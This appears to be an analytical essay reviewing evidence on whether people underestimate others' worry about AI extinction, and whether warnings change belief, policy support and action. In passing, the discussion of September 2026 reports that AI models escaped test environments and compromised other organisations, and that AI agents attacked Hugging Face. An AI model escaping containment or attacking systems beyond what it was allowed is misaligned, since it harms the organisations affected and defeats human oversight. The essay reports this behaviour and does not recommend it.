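Members of the same team found a larger error when they asked about 20 specific policies for protecting future generations. About 70% or more of Americans supported each one, and guesses of that support were 28 to 46 percentage points too low. But respondents had no neutral option, and the researchers counted people who only "somewhat" supported a policy as supporters, which probably made support look stronger than it was.

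Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for AI by asking people how worried they think others are about extinction and comparing their guesses with the truth. We therefore don't know whether Americans underestimate one another's concern, but there are reasons to suspect that they do. Sparkman and colleagues note that perceptions of public opinion can lag decades behind actual opinion, especially when views have changed recently and policy has not. Rethink Priorities also suggested that some Britons may have left AI off their lists of extinction risks for fear of looking silly.

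The result would depend heavily on which poll question people were asked about. If people with no idea guessed 50%, they would guess too low for Quinnipiac's poll, where 73% said they were concerned about human survival, and too high for The Argument's, where 27% of voters said AI was likely to cause extinction. A fair test would have to ask people to guess how others answered several questions of different strength, in their original wording.

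### Silence among researchers

Researchers have more to lose than the public from looking foolish about AI, because their careers depend on what other researchers think of them. Andrew Critch, who was drafting a long paper on AI and human survival in 2018, later recalled how hard it had been to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk. He thought they were afraid of looking weird. This difficulty was a major reason he cut his university post to about one day a week in 2022.

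Critch's account is one person's recollection, and someone who is sure of a danger may mistake disagreement for fear. He also says a potential co-author asked him to remove a passage on cognitive biases. That person's stated worry, that AI researchers would not know the psychology, is an ordinary reason to cut something from a paper.

However, survey results from the same period fit his account. In 2016, two years before those conversations, the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. If academics wouldn't acknowledge that risk in print, something other than disbelief was probably holding many of them back. To establish pluralistic ignorance, though, AI Impacts would also have had to ask researchers what they thought their colleagues would answer.

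Yudkowsky's 2017 essay describes a conference panel at which most of the famous AI researchers on stage agreed that AGI was very far off, while two others stayed quiet. From the audience, he asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers. One said a robot would not be able to put away the dishes without breaking them. The other said AI would not score 80% or 90% on a test of understanding ambiguous sentences, where the best recent score was between 50% and 60%. A few months later there was an unexpected breakthrough on that test, though the score stayed below 80%.

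He concluded that the panel's earlier confidence came from wanting to dampen hype and win applause rather than from a worked-out forecast. But the panellists may have hesitated simply because a two-year forecast is easy to check and embarrassing to get wrong. The exchange at least shows that a group can sound much surer together than its members are when someone asks for details.

Some researchers are quiet because they aren't worried. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers that the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues "suggests not". Few respondents named existential risk in reply to the survey's open question. Such a question could miss smaller worries about extinction, but fear of colleagues is a poor explanation for the result, since respondents were answering a survey and not speaking in front of their peers.

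### Was September 2026 a cascade?

The sudden spread of warnings in September 2026 resembles what happened in Granovetter's first crowd. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation post received 159 million views and Evan Hubinger's supporting post 41 million. Yet Hubinger had given similar warnings for years, and guessed in a 2022 talk that an AI system would kill us if it thought it could. Another safety researcher had resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and caused only a minor stir.

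In a threshold cascade, people who have kept quiet begin to speak because others have spoken. Hubinger doesn't fit that pattern, because he spoke up long before it was popular. Amodei, Altman and Musk don't fit it either, since they had all warned about AI before. The biggest change in September was in how many people listened.

Attention can cascade too, since people share what others are already sharing. Macy and Evtushenko cite experimental evidence that the choices of a few early movers can decide which cultural products succeed. Coxon's post may therefore have owed some of its success to luck, and an equally good warning from someone else could have gone unnoticed.

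Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, explains this differently, saying that by September 2026 people had better reasons to take a warning seriously, whether or not anyone else did. When Hubinger gave the 2022 talk, Claude did not exist, and Anthropic was not yet worth $965 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic's models had escaped from their test environments and compromised at least three other organisations, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

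Private worry should have risen along with public discussion if the main cause was new evidence, but much more slowly if it was a cascade. In December 2025, before any of these incidents, 75% of British adults were already concerned about a threat to humanity, which favours a cascade. But YouGov later found that British concern had grown, and American liberals had become much more worried since 2023, so private opinion was changing too.

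New evidence can also set off a cascade. If the break-in at Hugging Face made everyone slightly more willing to speak, someone who had been waiting for two others to speak might then have needed only one. In Granovetter's second crowd, that change would be enough to bring in everyone else. The most likely explanation for September is that the incidents made people more willing to listen, and that Coxon's post then spread partly because people saw others sharing it. Measuring how much each contributed would require having asked the same AI researchers, before and after, how worried they were, how worried they thought their colleagues were, and whether they had said anything in public.

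### When to trust a consensus

What others think can still be good evidence. Most of us believe that vaccines work because doctors agree that they do, and we are right to. A consensus deserves trust when the people who share it have examined the question independently, know enough to judge it, and would lose little by disagreeing. Climate science comes much closer to meeting these conditions than the study of AI risk, which has no comparable process for reaching agreement.

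Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and you ask experts to inspect it. Each expert calls a safe system safe 80% of the time and a dangerous one safe 30% of the time. If one expert says the system is safe, the chance of danger falls to 27%. If three experts inspect it separately and all say it is safe, the chance falls to 5%. But if the second and third only repeat what the first told them, the chance should stay at 27%. In the smoke-filled room, the calm of three other people may be even weaker evidence of safety than one expert's opinion, because nobody has inspected anything.

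Most opinions are neither fully independent nor simply copied. People read the same books, work with the same colleagues and make some of the same mistakes. If *n* people make estimates that are equally accurate, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 people are worth about five independent ones. The 2,778 researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey would also be worth about five, since at that correlation no number of people can be worth more. Nobody knows the real correlation among AI researchers, but a very large survey clearly adds less certainty than its size suggests.

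The same applies to people who are worried. Many of them learned the argument from Bostrom or Yudkowsky and discuss it in the same small circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached the conclusion independently. Someone weighing the two sides should ask how many people on each side worked through the question themselves, and give little weight to people who have said nothing.

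## Do warnings, or news that others are worried, change belief or action?

A warning about AI can change what people believe, which policies they support, or whether they will give up time, money or a job to act on it. It may change one of these without changing the others. Most experiments measure belief, usually within an hour of the warning. Several measure support for policies, and very few record what people do.

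### What people believe after a warning

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with a moderator for 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the anonymous answers of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event. On average, they raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment from 50.5% to 56.9%. They gave both estimates on the assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference.

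| How much they already knew about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them. The drop among self-described experts comes from only two people. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, there would have been a one-in-four chance that both moved down.

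The audience was not typical, since these people had chosen to attend a talk on why AI will kill everyone. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. People who seek out a speaker may also be readier to believe him, which could have affected how much their views changed. Only half the audience completed both surveys. If the other half did not change their minds at all, the average rise in the room was about 3 points, not 6. Soares and the moderator wrote the study themselves, and it had no comparison group and no later survey to check whether the change lasted.

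Experiments that recruit people without mentioning extinction avoid part of this problem. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles on AI's catastrophic risks. Afterward, the 97 Americans in the analysis had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to existential risk, that humans might lose control of AI. The researchers asked the same question about society before and after, but different questions about testing and control, so the wording could explain part of any change in those answers.

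A larger experiment, for a master's dissertation at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a mixture of the two, or no article. The frightening article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. Among those who read the frightening article, 9% called existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read no article. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines also made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the effect on belief seems real, though usually modest.

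Detail also makes warnings more worrying. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims increased it more than those about statistics. Extinction is hard to present this way because a story about one victim is not about the loss of everyone.

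All these experiments except the Harvard event gave people warnings with little or no reply. Outside an experiment, people also hear opposing views from figures such as Steven Pinker and President Trump. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls that show how much counterarguments can matter. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read an argument for the risk, and gave a new estimate. In the first round, where counterarguments appeared below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. In the main round of 500 people, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

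The first round was tiny, and at Harvard most of those who changed their minds became more worried even though they heard objections. But Soares could answer those objections, whereas the poll ended with the counterarguments. A campaigner who tests a warning without opposition will probably overestimate how well it will work in public.

### Which messages win support

In the Oxford experiment, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Support depended on how frightened people felt and whether they thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article did more to convince them that it would. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

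These results suggest that a warning should come with a believable remedy, which would also help people who stay silent because they think nothing can be done. The results are tentative because the experiment used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain them. The student who ran the experiment also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

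Trippenbach and colleagues got a worse result for extinction warnings. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. On average, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

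Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advocates policies on new technology. They accept that AI could cause extinction, so they have no obvious reason to make the subject look unpopular. But they recommend campaigning on everyday harms, and the test supports that advice.

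The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician, but nobody in the test had to do either. The method also measures only relative appeal. If a message about jobs would persuade 12% of readers to write to their representative and one about extinction would persuade 10%, the extinction message could finish last, just as it would if it persuaded nobody.

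How compelling people find an argument is a poor measure of how much it persuades them. AI Impacts included a dummy argument in its poll, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the risk. Similarly, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people in their own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. Jobs, the theme that won the test, may therefore be a weak way to get people to act together.

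Weapons of mass destruction also scored better than extinction, so some people may dislike abstract talk of extinction but respond to a specific way it could happen.

Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked after the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023, but from a very low base. Hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot. They hope that anger about such cases will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could later help prevent catastrophes. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do little about a superintelligence.

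### From attitude to action

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured attitudes and action separately. AI chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare. Signing required entering a name and email address. A persuasive conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

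The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign, increasing the signing rate by 16.2 points. Letting the chatbot combine all the strategies increased it most, by 23.7 points. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effects on attitudes and signing was only 0.18. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't prove that the two are unrelated, but it does show that a campaigner can't safely infer one from the other.

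The conversations mostly changed the attitudes of people who did not already support the petition, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it. None of the petitions was about AI risk, but if the pattern carries over, campaigners who want action may gain more by giving people who are already concerned something specific to do than by warning them again. Most Americans already tell pollsters they are concerned about human survival. However, signing a petition is easy, and participants were paid for their time.

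Strong feelings don't reliably produce action either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read emotional letters from an imagined future about climate change, some written as if by a relative. The letters increased empathy but did not consistently change what the parents did.

### News that experts agree

A campaigner can warn people about a danger by reporting how many experts think it is real, rather than arguing the case directly. Psychologists have studied this approach mainly for climate change, using the "gateway belief" model. The "gateway" is what a person thinks experts believe. In this model, learning that experts agree makes the person more likely to believe in the danger and worry about it, and belief and worry then increase support for action.

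A 2024 test of 10,527 people in 27 countries shows how much of the effect is lost between the message and action. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The table gives each effect as the chance that a random person who saw the message would score higher than a random person who did not. A chance of 50% means no effect.

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of a higher score |
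|---|---|---|
| Correct idea of how far scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52–53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

Effects shrink like this because each step passes on only part of the change before it. Suppose the message raises perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support for action by 0.5. Support then rises by

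0.47 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.047 standard deviations.

An experiment would need about 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Researchers often estimate the later steps from correlations instead, which is less reliable because they can randomly choose who sees the message but not whose beliefs it changes.

Small effects can still matter if a message reaches millions of people cheaply. The climate message had a larger effect on people who had not heard it before and on those who were most mistaken about what scientists think. Few people know what AI researchers believe, so a message about AI might have a larger effect than the climate message did.

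The model has some support from research on AI, though not on AI's dangers. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on AI that benefits society. People who were told that scientists agreed about it perceived more agreement, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards the technology. This in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it. The effects varied with people's confidence in what scientists can achieve together. Companies could therefore use messages about consensus to promote AI as readily as campaigners could use them to warn people about it.

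The main obstacle to copying the climate message is that AI experts disagree. A campaigner could quote the share of experts in Field's survey who wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks, and an AI company could quote the share who thought those risks overstated. Both quotations would be accurate but misleading. An honest message could say that many experts take the danger seriously, but not that they have established that it is real. It would also have to say that most researchers in AI Impacts' survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

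People may also draw conclusions about the experts who warn them. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, proposes that people learn about climate scientists, as well as the climate, from a consensus message. The researchers who warn about AI often work for the companies building it. Someone who hears that these researchers fear extinction might conclude that the danger is real, or that people who keep building AI despite that fear can't be trusted.

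The closest thing to a direct test is AI Impacts' informal poll. One of its eleven arguments was that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. It did worse than every other argument at raising people's estimates. A reader of the results suggested that the 5% figure may have pulled estimates down, because participants had started with a median of 11%.

If so, the argument did not necessarily fail. Someone who guesses 11% and then learns that experts say 5% is sensible to lower the guess. Telling people what experts think may make them better informed but less worried, which is a problem for campaigners who want to raise concern. The poll is weak evidence, though, because only about 45 people read each argument in the main round and AI Impacts did not check the analysis carefully.

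Nobody appears to have run a large experiment on this question. In a good one, researchers would tell one group the experts' median estimate of the risk, another the share of experts who put it at 10% or more, a third the full range of estimates, and a comparison group none of this. They would then measure belief, support for specific laws and real donations, and contact everyone again a few months later.

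### News that other people are worried

If people stay silent because they think nobody else is worried, telling them that others are worried should help them speak up. The evidence again comes from climate change. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* reports a study of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others held views favourable to climate action. The gap ranged from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

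Learning the true figures changed very little. At most, people became slightly more willing to express their own opinion, which is the first change to expect if misjudging others' views keeps people quiet. The estimated increase was about 0.05 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.02 to 0.11, so the true effect may be zero.

Other corrections have sometimes worked. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) call the evidence mixed and note that corrections tend to work best where people are most mistaken. They tested whether AI models could predict such mistakes, but did not test the effect of correcting them. In survey data from 125 countries, people underestimated others' willingness to give 1% of their income to fight climate change by an average of 28.7 points. That is larger than any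 error in the 11-country study, so correcting it might have more effect.

Combining expert and public opinion may also be more effective than using either alone. Sustainability Online's *US consumers more likely to support environmental issues when backed by scientists* reports that Americans who saw that both scientists and ordinary citizens endorsed environmental solutions were willing to act on the advice, even when powerful institutions opposed it. Some donated money or engaged with real posts on social media. These actions are more encouraging than a change in stated opinion, although sharing a post takes almost no effort.

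Nobody yet knows whether people misjudge how worried others are about AI, and the effect of correcting them would depend on the statistic used. Hearing how many Americans are concerned about human survival might encourage a worried person to speak, but hearing how few voters think extinction is likely might discourage them.

The climate experiments also usually inform each participant privately, so the information doesn't become common knowledge. A weak result from a private correction is therefore only limited evidence about what a public announcement or a signed letter would do.

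### After the warnings of September 2026

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that extinction messages had not produced sustained mobilisation, and they were probably right at the time. Ten months later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and a message almost entirely about extinction reached a very large audience.

Politicians reacted first. On 9 September, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) reported criticism of Congress for ignoring the danger. Two days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". By early December, members had proposed three major bills. Nothing comparable had followed the 2023 statement so quickly, so the claim that extinction warnings cannot move politics now looks too strong.

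Ordinary people mostly did things that took little effort. Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, an online petition for binding federal safety laws, had 29,455 signatures by late October. Resistbot's *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a letter to Congress that cites Coxon's warning, had 1,577 by late September. At most about one in 3,400 of the American adults who are very concerned about AI threatening human survival signed the Care2 petition, though most of the rest had probably never seen it.

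Fewer people joined street protests. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters on 17 September. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November and hundreds at a London march on 5 December. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, helped organise the December march, which also opposed new data centres, so some marchers may have come for environmental reasons.

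The warnings did help bring different causes together. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the campaign page for a protest on 20 October, quotes a warning that AI could kill all humans. It lists 18 partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. Their support suggests that campaigners can raise extinction and everyday concerns together. But an organisation can support the protest without persuading its members to leave work.

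People inside the industry have taken greater risks. Coxon gave up a job, and according to the letter on Resistbot, nearly 1,400 AI employees signed an appeal for the US government to slow the automation of AI development. People in the industry know more about AI than most and have more influence over it, so a warning that moves a thousand of them to act could matter more than one that brings a thousand outsiders to a rally.

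None of this isolates the effect of the extinction message, which came at the same time as a resignation, a series of break-ins by AI agents and a call from Anthropic's chief executive for a slowdown. A warning about jobs from the same people in the same month might have drawn bigger crowds.

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that politicians won't stand up to the industry until voters give AI a higher priority. Events so far are consistent with that, since technology did not rise in Gallup's September poll and none of the three bills had become law by early December. But Congress seldom passes a major law within three months, even when voters demand one, so it is too early to say whether politicians will act on the warnings without more public pressure.
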